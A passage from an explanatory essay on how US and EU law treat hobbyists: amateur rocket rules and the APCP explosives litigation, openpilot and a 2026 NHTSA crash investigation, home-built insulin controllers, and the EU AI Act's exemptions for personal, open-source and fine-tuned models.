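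The FAA also lowered its proposed Class 2 ceiling in response to comments from 33 clubs, other groups and individuals. It had proposed 163,840 newton-seconds, the upper limit for Q motors. Several commenters asked for a quarter of that, 40,960, which would match the O-motor limit in Tripoli's safety code and in the National Fire Protection Association's code for high-power rockets. Some noted that rockets with larger motors could climb above 25,000 feet and belonged in the stricter class. The FAA agreed, and added that most amateur flights were already below the lower limit.

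Some commenters on the rule had asked for more scrutiny of the largest hobby rockets. They probably gave up little, because few of them flew rockets that large. The FAA expected to issue 200 waivers a year under the new rule, 198 for Class 2 rockets and two for Class 3.

The FAA had planned separate classes for model rockets weighing up to 454 grams and up to 1,500 grams. The National Association of Rocketry ran flight simulations showing that the heavier models fly slower and lower, but the FAA found in its own analysis that they could still do more damage on the ground. The FAA merged the two classes because neither could affect air traffic, and it left careless launches near people and buildings to local law.

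Hobbyists also spared the FAA a lot of paperwork. The proposal seemed to require details of every rocket at an event. One commenter calculated that a flyer might bring 10 rockets, each with 10 possible motors and about 10 combinations of launch pad and parachute, for 1,000 possibilities. With 100 flyers, the application could run to 100,000 pages, in triplicate. The final rule lets clubs keep filing one application for the whole year, listing only the largest size, power and altitude they expect.

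The FAA turned down some other requests. A Californian club wanted to raise the overall ceiling from 889,600 to 1,310,720 newton-seconds, the upper limit for T motors, because the lower figure falls in the middle of a letter class. Several commenters asked the FAA to let flyers meet the requirement to describe safety procedures by flying under a club's safety code. The FAA replied that the clubs might change their codes, and it would then be bound by their decisions. Congress later gave drone clubs a similar role in setting safety rules, subject to FAA review.

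The FAA based its light treatment of the hobby on the safety record. The two national clubs had reported no serious accidents, and launches had not harmed people outside the hobby. That is good evidence about the small rockets that make up nearly all launches, but much weaker evidence about Class 3 rockets, which get only a couple of waivers a year. The FAA had noted in its 2007 proposal that some recent attempts to reach 100 kilometers had failed and dropped debris outside the cleared areas. It recognized that larger rockets could be considerably riskier, so it requires Class 3 flyers to predict where the pieces will land.

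### Is rocket fuel an explosive?

The exemption from launch licensing did not cover rocket fuel. Most high-power hobby motors burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had listed as an explosive since 1971. Federal law requires a license or permit to make, sell or obtain explosives, and requires that they be stored securely.

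At first this hardly affected hobbyists, because ATF exempted toy model rockets. In 1994 it told a motor company that the exemption covered only motors with no more than 62.5 grams of propellant. The exemption also didn't cover propellant that flyers bought in pieces to load into reusable motors. Under the law, owners of larger rockets were now handling explosives.

The clubs asked ATF to take APCP off the list, and in 2000 they sued. Under the statute, a material is an explosive if its main or common purpose is to "function by explosion." ATF's definition of explosion covered both detonation, as with dynamite, and deflagration, a slower reaction that is still much faster than ordinary burning. The clubs and ATF disagreed over whether APCP burns fast enough to deflagrate.

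A federal appeals court ruled for the clubs in 2006 in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (FindLaw). The court faulted ATF for saying that deflagration was "much faster" than ordinary burning without defining how much faster. ATF had quoted a textbook that measured deflagration in meters per second and ordinary burning in millimeters per second. The only figures for APCP in the record ranged from 3.81 to 101.6 millimeters per second, and the clubs argued that even the highest was about ten times too slow. ATF had done no tests and asked the judges to trust its expertise.

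The court sent the case back, and that October ATF reaffirmed its decision. In March 2009, the federal trial court in Washington threw out the classification in *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009) because ATF still hadn't explained why it rejected the evidence of slower burning. The judge found that removing the classification posed no serious threat to public safety. Neither court held that APCP isn't an explosive, and ATF remained free to try again with better reasons or to ask Congress to change the law.

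In its *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009), ATF told licensees that nobody needed a federal explosives permit for APCP or for motors containing only APCP. The explosives laws still covered black-powder rocket motors and many igniters. ATF still encouraged license holders to lock up their APCP but could no longer require it.

The clubs won because ATF's reasoning was poor, and they would have had the same case if they had been selling the propellant. The litigation took nine years, which few hobbyists could have managed on their own, although John Taylor beat the FAA over drone registration without a lawyer.

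### Companies flying as amateurs

Since the exemption doesn't depend on purpose, companies have used it openly. *FAA smooths path to commercial spaceflight* (Rush, 2012) reports that UP Aerospace had launched six rockets since 2006 for more than fifty customers, using airspace waivers and no launch license. Its Spaceloft rockets carried experiments to the edge of space, where they spent a few minutes nearly weightless. Masten Space Systems and Armadillo Aerospace flew Class 3 rockets while developing larger vehicles.

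According to Rush, the Spaceloft could fly higher than 150 kilometers. That fits awkwardly with a definition that covers only rockets that "cannot" do so. Presumably the definition refers to what the rocket can do with the load it carries on a given flight.

This wasn't a loophole in the way that selling "amateur" amplifiers to truckers was. The amplifier companies relied on an exemption that assumed users were trained and licensed, which their customers weren't. UP Aerospace's rockets had to meet the same safety limits as anyone else's. The FAA's *Amateur Rockets* openly describes amateur launches as "often a first step in launch program development."

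There are still reasons to treat a company differently. Like a paid drone pilot, it has clients waiting. A licensed operator must carry liability insurance or show that it can pay for damage, while the amateur rules don't require insurance. Clubs insure their own launches, but a company flying alone has to arrange its own insurance.

### When a company wanted a license

That difference over insurance soon caused a problem. In August 2011 NASA chose seven companies to carry experiments to the edge of space and back under its Flight Opportunities Program. It required them to hold FAA launch licenses so that the insurance rules would apply. But some of their rockets were small enough to count as amateur, and the licensing regulations excluded amateur rockets, so the FAA couldn't accept license applications for them. At least one company asked for a license and was unwilling to change its flights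 just so they would no longer count as amateur.

The FAA's *Voluntary Licensing of Amateur Rocket Operations* (August 2012) would have let operators of Class 3 rockets apply for a license. Anyone who took one would leave the amateur rules and accept all the duties of a licensed launcher. The FAA expected about ten licenses in five years, at a cost of $1.8 million to the government and $2 million to the operators. It considered the change harmless enough to issue the rule without the usual round of comments first, and planned to withdraw it if anyone objected.

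Several people objected, and the FAA withdrew the rule on November 8, less than three months after publishing it. The FAA's *Voluntary Licensing of Amateur Rocket Operations; Withdrawal* (2012) lists their reasons. Some commenters worried about the cost of preparing and reviewing applications, both to small businesses and to the government. They also raised indemnification, the government's conditional promise to pay injury claims that exceed a licensed operator's insurance. Others doubted that amateur rockets could meet the licensing requirements, or that the requirements made sense for vehicles so small. Some thought the change might create safety problems.

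The objection about indemnification was serious, because a company that chose a license would have gained government backing for its risks as well as new duties. The objection about cost to small businesses is harder to understand, since nobody had to apply. Perhaps commenters feared that customers would follow NASA and require licenses, which would have made the choice less voluntary than it looked.

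UP Aerospace stayed in business. NASA paid for a flight in November 2015 that carried four experiments to an altitude of about 75 miles, and UP Aerospace (2025) announced another successful launch in November 2025.

### Up against the ceiling

Hobbyists have now nearly reached the legal altitude limit of 150 kilometers, or about 492,000 feet. On October 20, 2024, students from the University of Southern California launched Aftershock II, a 13-foot rocket weighing 322 pounds, from the Black Rock Desert in Nevada. USC Rocket Propulsion Laboratory's *spaceshot 2024* gives its peak altitude as 470,400 feet, plus or minus 27,300. The previous amateur record, from 2004, was more than 80,000 feet lower.

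Aftershock II probably stayed under the limit, but it may have gone over, because the top of the students' error range is 497,700 feet. The range covers three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 9,100 feet and the limit is about 2.4 standard deviations above the estimate. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the rocket exceeded the limit is a little under one percent.

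Trying to beat Aftershock II's record would risk exceeding the altitude limit. The height a rocket coasts to after its motor burns out grows roughly with the square of its speed, so going 2 or 3 percent faster than Aftershock II would be enough to reach the limit. A team member told LAist, in *USC student team launches rocket roughly 90 miles into the air*, that trying to beat the record while hoping not to go slightly too high would be "questionable." The team would need a permit to aim above the limit.

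Aftershock II's motor delivered 51,529 pound-seconds, about a quarter of the legal limit on total impulse. It burned for 16.3 seconds, so under the rules before 2009 the students would have needed a license for that reason alone. The separation rule matters more at this height, since a quarter of 470,400 feet is about 22 miles, and few places outside a desert have that much empty land.

The same team launched another rocket, Daybreak, on April 18, 2026. It reached 331,790 feet, high enough to count as space, and carried equipment for student groups at three other universities. *Students Design and Build a Rocket to Carry Payloads to Space* (Bathurst, 2026) reports that the team now wants to be able to carry commercial and scientific payloads regularly.

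Students could charge a company to carry its instrument on an amateur rocket, as long as the rocket stayed within the limits on impulse and altitude. By contrast, a radio amateur who sent messages for customers would be breaking the law, and a hobby drone pilot would need a commercial certificate to do paid work.

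## Self-built driving software and insulin controllers

No American statute has an amateur category for people who install driving software in their own cars or build their own insulin controllers. They have no license class like amateur radio's and no equivalent of the 51 percent rule for home-built aircraft. But federal safety law mostly applies to those who make and sell things, so people are largely free to modify what they own. In effect, the law draws a line at release, though nobody set out to draw it there. Both groups of hobbyists have relied on this for about a decade, running software that moves a car or the plunger of an insulin pump.

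### The $999 box that never shipped

In September 2016 George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the first iPhone, announced the Comma One, an add-on for certain Hondas. It would sit by the rear-view mirror and steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watched the road. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reports that Hotz compared the $999 device to Tesla's Autopilot and said it wouldn't make a car self-driving.

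On October 27 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, sent Hotz's company, Comma.ai, a letter and an order to answer 15 questions. They included how an owner would install the device, when it would ship and what evidence the company had that it was safe. Comma had until November 10 to reply or face a fine of $21,000 a day. The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) quotes the main request: "We strongly encourage you to delay selling or deploying your product." According to TTNews, NHTSA also reminded Hotz in the letter that the venture would count as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment.

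Hotz cancelled the Comma One the next day, tweeting a preference for "building amazing tech" over "dealing with regulators and lawyers."

NHTSA hadn't banned anything. American carmakers don't need approval before they sell a car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, and no standard covered driver assistance. NHTSA's main power is to order recalls of defective products. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that the agency wanted the same assurance of safety from Comma as from everyone else, and suggests that having to answer under oath helped scare Hotz off. That seems right about the agency's aims. Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) makes the best point on the other side, that much of the letter would also have applied to Tesla and other carmakers. But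 those companies had lawyers and test records, and a startup with a few employees may have had little to send.

### Free code, and a device to run it

About a month later, on November 30, 2016, Comma published its driving software, openpilot, for anyone to download. It also published plans for a device to run the software, which owners could build from a smartphone, a 3D-printed case and a circuit board. Comma seems to have reasoned that NHTSA regulates products, and that free code and a set of plans aren't a product.

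Few drivers want to solder a circuit board, and Comma soon went back to selling hardware. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999, the same price planned for the Comma One. The software is still free and distributed separately. According to the instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, *openpilot* requires a supported device, and during setup the owner can enter the web address of the software to install. The software can be Comma's official version or a "fork," a copy that someone else has modified.

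Cameras on the openpilot device film the road, and a neural network (a program trained on recorded driving) works out where the car should go. The device sends commands through a cable into the car's internal network, and the car's own controllers turn the wheel or apply the brakes. On some car models openpilot controls both steering and speed, and on others it only steers while the factory cruise control keeps the distance from the car ahead. The driver can take over by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. A camera facing the driver checks for distraction.

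Federal law prohibits manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a car needs to meet safety standards, but the ban doesn't mention owners. It therefore doesn't cover owners who install openpilot on their own cars, while a garage that installed it for customers would face more legal risk. Separating the hardware from the code leaves installation to the owner, who has the most legal freedom to do it.

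A comma owner installs the software by typing an address and plugging in a cable, whereas an aircraft kit leaves the buyer most of the work. Many comma owners are ordinary drivers who want a better feature. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, writes for owners of Rivian electric trucks, many of whom use openpilot for hands-off driving on roads where Rivian's own system won't work.

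### Five crashes

Comma now reports that its devices are in more than 30,000 cars of more than 350 models, and that these cars have driven about 415 million miles. That total includes miles people drove unaided. In 2025, when the total was a little over 100 million miles, openpilot had driven about 56 percent of them.

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a defect investigation covering openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices from the last three generations. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. The agency found that the software "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

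The best-documented fatal crash happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane, with its warning lights on, for an earlier accident. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot that Comma didn't write. NHTSA is asking whether drivers in the other crashes were also using forks.

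None of this proves that openpilot caused the crashes. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an analysis in a Chinese trade magazine, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. Factory systems have the same weakness. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two 2024 crashes in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, and found federal oversight of such systems insufficient.

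A rough calculation can't show whether openpilot is more dangerous than an unaided driver. Three deaths in 415 million miles is about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles. If openpilot drove 56 percent of those miles and was driving in both fatal crashes, its rate was about 1.3. The American average is around 1.2, but it includes dangerous rural roads and city streets, while people tend to use openpilot on highways, where deaths are rarer. NHTSA may also not know of every crash. With only two fatal crashes, one more or one fewer would change the answer.

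The investigation is still at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. Its purpose, as quoted in Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026), is to "evaluate system performance and safeguards." The next stage would be an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The latest investigations NHTSA lists, opened between October 23 and November 19, don't include one for Comma. Comma released another version of openpilot in October.

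### How a home-built insulin controller works

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin damages the body over years and can cause a dangerous buildup of acids within days. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and death within hours. Many patients wear a pump, which drips in insulin all day, and a sensor, which measures their glucose every five minutes. Until recently the two devices didn't communicate, so patients had to calculate doses themselves, including at night.

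Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, slept through her glucose sensor's alarms, so in 2013 she and Scott Leibrand built a louder one. By the end of that year they had a small computer adjusting her insulin pump automatically. In 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS, the open artificial pancreas system. Other volunteers wrote Loop for iPhones and AndroidAPS for Android phones.

The core of the OpenAPS calculation is simple. In an invented example, a user's glucose is 170 milligrams per deciliter and the target is 100. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40, and one unit from earlier doses has yet to take effect. The program predicts that glucose will fall to 170 − 40 = 130, which is 30 above the target, so the user needs another 30/40 = 0.75 units. The pump normally delivers 1 unit an hour. To deliver the extra 0.75 units over the next half hour, the program raises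 the rate to 1 + 0.75/0.5 = 2.5 units an hour.

Five minutes later a new reading arrives and the program calculates again. If it predicts that glucose will fall too low, it cuts the insulin rate, to zero if necessary. The real program also accounts for meals and for recent readings that didn't match its predictions.

By default, OpenAPS won't set an insulin rate above three times the highest in the user's normal schedule, which here means 3 units an hour. Each change also expires, usually after half an hour, so the pump goes back to its normal rate if the phone's battery dies. These limits can't protect someone from a sensor that keeps reading too high.

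### Why everyone builds a copy

AndroidAPS is not available in app stores, so users download its source code and compile the app on their own computers. According to the project's documentation, they may build the app for themselves but must not give a copy to anyone else.

Under American law, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it puts most new insulin controllers into commercial distribution, and usually has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. A person who builds a controller and wears it isn't distributing anything, like the patients in Torrance and von Hippel's account who try their own treatments. European product law has a similar trigger, "placing on the market," which the EU AI Act borrows.

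Whoever compiles the software therefore counts as its maker, but compiling is little evidence of skill, and it has become easier. Loop users once needed a Mac, but they can now follow instructions in a browser and have GitHub's computers build the app. Many also build it for a child, which means supplying it to another person, though no regulator seems to have treated a parent as a distributor.

The projects have added their own checks. AndroidAPS won't start automatic dosing until the user has completed a series of objectives, including a quiz and a period of approving each change by hand. These objectives serve part of the same purpose as the amateur radio exam, and they test the skill that matters. But because the code is open, anyone who can edit it can remove the requirement.

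### A warning, a trial and a clearance

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against using diabetes devices it had not authorized. It had received a report of a patient who used unauthorized software to interpret a sensor's signal and an unauthorized controller to dose insulin. The software repeatedly overstated the patient's glucose, so the controller gave too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment for an overdose. The agency was right to publicize this, because two homemade parts that each seem to work can fail together. But it was a single report, and the FDA didn't take action against the volunteers who wrote the code.

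The next month, Medtronic, a large pump maker, recalled some older pumps because a stranger nearby could send them commands by radio. Hobbyists had been buying those same pumps secondhand because their own controllers could send them commands too.

Better evidence came from the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 97 people with type 1 diabetes, 48 of them children, to use either a version of AndroidAPS running the OpenAPS algorithm (44 people) or a sensor and pump without automatic dosing (53 people). The main measure was the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

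The share of the day spent in the healthy blood sugar range rose from 61.2 to 71.2 percent with the controller and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the gap at 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar or a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Two people withdrew from the controller group because their devices kept losing connection. When the comparison group later switched to the controller, its share rose to about the same level.

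This is good evidence that the calculation works but weaker evidence about building the app at home, because participants had a standard set of equipment and a research team to help them. The trial also didn't compare the controller with a commercial automatic system, and Lewis was one of its authors.

Lum and colleagues (2021) had already followed 558 people using Loop in ordinary life for six months. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Episodes of severe low blood sugar fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 people per year. The real drop was probably smaller, because the first figure came from participants' memories of the previous three months, and people may start a new treatment after a bad spell.

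Tidepool, an American nonprofit, used evidence from that study when it applied in December 2020 for FDA clearance of an app derived from Loop. The FDA cleared the app, Tidepool Loop, in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. Tidepool still needed a pump maker to work with before patients could use it. A pump called twiist, which uses Tidepool's software, reached American customers in 2025. Patients who don't want to wait for such partnerships can still compile Loop.

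### Who gets hurt

An error in an insulin controller usually harms the person wearing it, but a user whose glucose drops while driving can hit someone, and a seven-year-old doesn't choose the software a parent installs. Injecting insulin by hand carries similar risks, and it is difficult and often goes wrong. The CREATE comparison group spent nearly half its time outside the target glucose range, so a homemade controller can be an improvement without being perfect.

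Openpilot has a harder standard to beat. Ordinary driving kills about one person per 80 million miles, and some of those killed are in other cars or on foot. The driver shares the danger and so has a reason to pay attention, but the two people who died in Louisiana were passengers. If an officer had been in the police car, the crash might also have harmed someone who had never heard of openpilot.

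It is also much harder to check whether the driving software helps. Glucose readings arrive every five minutes, so a trial of 97 people could show a clear difference in 24 weeks. Road deaths are so rare that hundreds of millions of miles of driving haven't been enough to show one. The usual argument for exempting tinkerers, that they mostly endanger themselves, fits the insulin projects well but openpilot poorly.

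### Evasion or sharing?

Critics can reasonably call Comma's arrangement evasion. The company wrote the software, sells the device that runs it and supplies the address buyers type in to install it. In effect, Comma split the Comma One into hardware and software that the buyer recombines. NHTSA appears to take this view, since its investigation named both the devices and openpilot. As Lambert notes, the agency also quoted Comma's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have." The FCC took a similar view of the convertible "10-meter" radios that truck stops sold.

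The defense is that openpilot's code really is shared. Anyone can read, copy and change it, which is more than Ford or Tesla allows, and outsiders can find its mistakes. American appeals courts have held that source code is speech, most clearly in *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about encryption. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, the court still allowed limits on code because of what it does. The defense protects someone who publishes driving code, but it doesn't help much with a sale of hardware advertised for running that code.

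It is also hard to say what Comma evaded. It needed no approval in 2016, and the split hasn't stopped NHTSA from investigating in 2026. It mainly avoided having to show evidence of safety before launch, which American law doesn't routinely require of carmakers either. On balance, the official version looks like one product sold in two pieces, and NHTSA is right to investigate it as one.

The insulin projects have a much better claim to be sharing, since the volunteers sell nothing. Pump and sensor manufacturers got their devices authorized for ordinary use and generally didn't advertise them for homemade controllers. When Tidepool wanted to give patients a finished app, it sought FDA clearance.

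FrogPilot is harder to place. Its developers really are sharing code, as the insulin volunteers are, but FrogPilot was apparently running in the crash in Louisiana. Comma forbids forks to weaken the driver-monitoring system, but its main sanction is to ban them from its servers, and a car can drive without those. If NHTSA finds a defect, it can make Comma recall its devices or correct the official software. Recalling a fork from everyone who has a copy would be much harder. The agency could press Comma to sell only devices that refuse unapproved software, much as the FCC requires amplifiers that buyers can't easily convert. That would probably make the roads a little safer, and it would end most hobby work on openpilot.

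## The EU AI Act: personal use, open-source release and modified models

The EU's AI Act has no category for amateurs, but its exclusions for personal use, unfinished work, noncommercial supply and open-source release together cover most of what a hobbyist does. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) follows the pattern of EU product safety laws for products such as toys and machinery. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name. Deployers, who use a system in their work, have fewer duties.

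The Act also separates models from systems. A file of weights is a model, and adding an interface, such as a chat window, creates a system. The Act bans a few kinds of system, such as those that score people on their social behavior. It sets demanding rules for "high-risk" systems, like those that screen job applicants, and lighter transparency rules for chatbots and tools that generate media. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products.

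Suppose the hobbyist who fine-tuned a small open-weight model on old sea stories lives in Ghent. They would encounter these provisions one at a time.

### Using the model at home

Article 2(10) exempts people using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer also excludes them. Someone who chats with the sea-story model for fun therefore has no deployer duties.

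Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices, the exclusion for personal use covers a person who uses facial recognition at home to control who comes through the front door. It does not cover activities that regularly earn the person money. A hobbyist who starts using a model to write paid copy for a cruise line becomes a deployer, although deployers of an ordinary chatbot have few duties.

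It is less clear whether use stays purely personal once the results reach the public. Suppose the hobbyist generates a realistic video of the mayor reciting a sea story and posts it online. Under Article 50, a company that did this would have to disclose that the video was artificial. The hobbyist could claim the exclusion, but the Court of Justice has narrowly read a similar exclusion in EU data protection law for "purely personal or household" activity. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court denied that exclusion to a church volunteer who had posted details about colleagues on a web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it denied the exclusion to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. The court may well read the AI Act the same way.

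The exclusion also has no safety conditions. Lawmakers knew that private use can affect other people, because they mentioned it in recital 13 of the Act's preamble, immediately after the exclusion. A recreational drone pilot in the United States has to take a test, register and keep the drone in sight, but a hobbyist whose agent writes to strangers all night has no duties as a deployer under the Act, as long as the purpose is personal. The lack of conditions was reasonable for software that only answers its user, but it suits agents badly.

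### Building it

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happen before anyone places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. This covers the hobbyist's work collecting sea stories and fine-tuning a model on them. It also covers work in a company's laboratory, because the exclusion depends on timing, regardless of purpose or size. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

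The personal-use exemption in Article 2(10) covers only deployers. A person who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider, and the Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system for one's own use. Read literally, these provisions could make a hobbyist who builds and runs a personal agent its provider, with a duty under Article 50 to make sure that the people who interact with it know it is an AI.

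Lawmakers probably didn't mean to regulate home computers this way, and the hobbyist could answer that a private agent isn't in service under anyone's name or trademark. But the duty is sensible for an agent that emails strangers, and meeting it takes only a line of text, much like giving an amateur radio call sign.

### Uploading it

A hobbyist who puts the model on Hugging Face becomes its provider only if doing so places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity," whether or not anyone pays. Free supply can therefore be commercial, as when Alibaba gives away Qwen models to promote its business, but supply outside any commercial activity doesn't count. The EU no longer regulates drones by whether they are flown commercially, but its rules for model providers depend on both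 commercial purpose and release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give uploading a model to a public repository for the first time as one example of placing it on the market. The provider is the person who uploads the model, not the repository's owner. The examples don't mention hobbyists, but the Commission refers readers to its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules. Under the *Blue Guide*, occasional supplies by hobbyists are not, in principle, commercial, and officials should judge each case by how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends.

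Releasing one sea-story model for free is therefore almost certainly noncommercial, while publishing a new model every week and living on fan subscriptions is almost certainly commercial. Many active hobbyists are somewhere between the two, with a donation button and a few hundred euros a year, and they have no set figure for judging which side they are on. American drone pilots who sometimes sell their footage have the same problem.

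The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including developers who live elsewhere. When a company builds somebody else's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the original developer as the model's provider, even if the developer first released it outside the EU. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU market, but a license with that exclusion would probably not qualify as open source, because the Commission's test requires access for anyone interested, without unfair discrimination by country.

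### What open source excuses

Two provisions help people who publish their work under a free and open-source license. One of them, Article 2(12), excludes AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. This exemption removes few duties, because the Act places substantial duties on the systems in those three categories and almost none on most others.

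The hobbyist might also write a free app with a chat window for the sea-story model. If supplying the app counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service, the app must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark the text it generates in a machine-readable way. An open license does not remove either duty. It also would not exempt a free tool for ranking job applicants, which would be high-risk, or an app for making sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Act has banned since December 2, 2026.

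Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which cover general-purpose models, remove more obligations. The table shows which obligations apply to whom. The Act applies the label "systemic risk" to the most advanced models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's provider | Ordinary release | Open-source release | Open-source release with systemic risk |
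|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

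The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because, as the Commission points out, publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. That is a fair reason, and a summary is not much work for someone who knows what they trained on. A copyright policy is harder because it means detecting and respecting website owners' opt-outs from data mining.

To qualify, providers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They also can't make money from the model itself, and recital 103 and the Commission's guidelines explain where that line falls:

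- Charging commercial users while letting academics use the model free counts as monetization. So does offering the model only on the provider's own website with paid advertising.
- Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts too, unless the data serves only the model's security.
- Selling optional support or a premium version doesn't count, as long as the model itself stays free and usable without them.
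- Uploading to an open repository isn't monetization in itself, and the rule doesn't apply to transactions between microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten staff and small revenues.

A hobbyist who accepts voluntary donations should pass, but one who gives paying supporters a new model a month before everyone else probably fails, at least for that month, because they are charging for access.

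The open-source exemption depends on the license as well as on whether the model is monetized. Under the Commission's reading, anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A license that allows only noncommercial use disqualifies it, as does one that requires companies to ask permission once they reach a certain number of users.

Amateur radio operators get lighter rules in return for staying out of commerce. Under the AI Act, a hobbyist who licenses a model for noncommercial use only, perhaps to stop companies from profiting from it, loses the open-source exemptions, while a company that allows commercial use keeps them. This rule makes sense if the aim is to reward sharing, which is the reason given in recital 102, but it isn't an amateur exemption.

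Critics worried that large developers would claim exemptions meant for real open source by publishing model weights under "open-ish" licenses, which restrict what people may do with them. Meta's Llama licenses, the best-known example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms addresses most of this concern, but the Commission also accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's traditional definition allows no restriction on fields of use, so a license can count as open source under the AI Act without meeting that definition. A hobbyist who adds a ban on weapons work to a license has to guess whether the ban is proportionate.

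A hobbyist may have no choice about the license, since a fine-tuned Llama model has to carry Llama's terms. This rarely matters, because the duties in the table apply only to providers of general-purpose models, and people who fine-tune at home almost never become providers.

### When a model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities, which are hard to test, so the Commission uses training compute as its main indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That is about as much compute as developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters.

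A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually capable.

The consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that some of its example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The final threshold therefore leaves much small noncommercial work outside the chapter, regardless of who did it.

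The Commission estimates training compute with the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. If a group of volunteers trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, it uses 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the 10²³ threshold. The Commission's examples assume that an A100 data-center chip delivers about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. At that speed the project needs about 220,000 chip-hours, or around $330,000 at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. Volunteers with a generous sponsor could do this, and they would have to write a copyright policy and a data summary if the release counted as commercial. The Commission would usually treat the group's coordinator as the provider.

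Nobody does this on a gaming PC. A card that delivers 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would need about 95 years.

### One third of the original training

The sea-story model is a modified version of somebody else's general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after a modification. Recital 97 mentions only that people can modify models into new ones. If every modification made its author a provider, hundreds of thousands of uploaders might have to check their duties under the Act.

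The Commission decided that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses computing as the indicator, so the modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. If the hobbyist fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of sea stories in three passes, the 30 million training tokens take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The gaming card would finish the fine-tuning in about 10 hours and would need about 190 years to reach the threshold.

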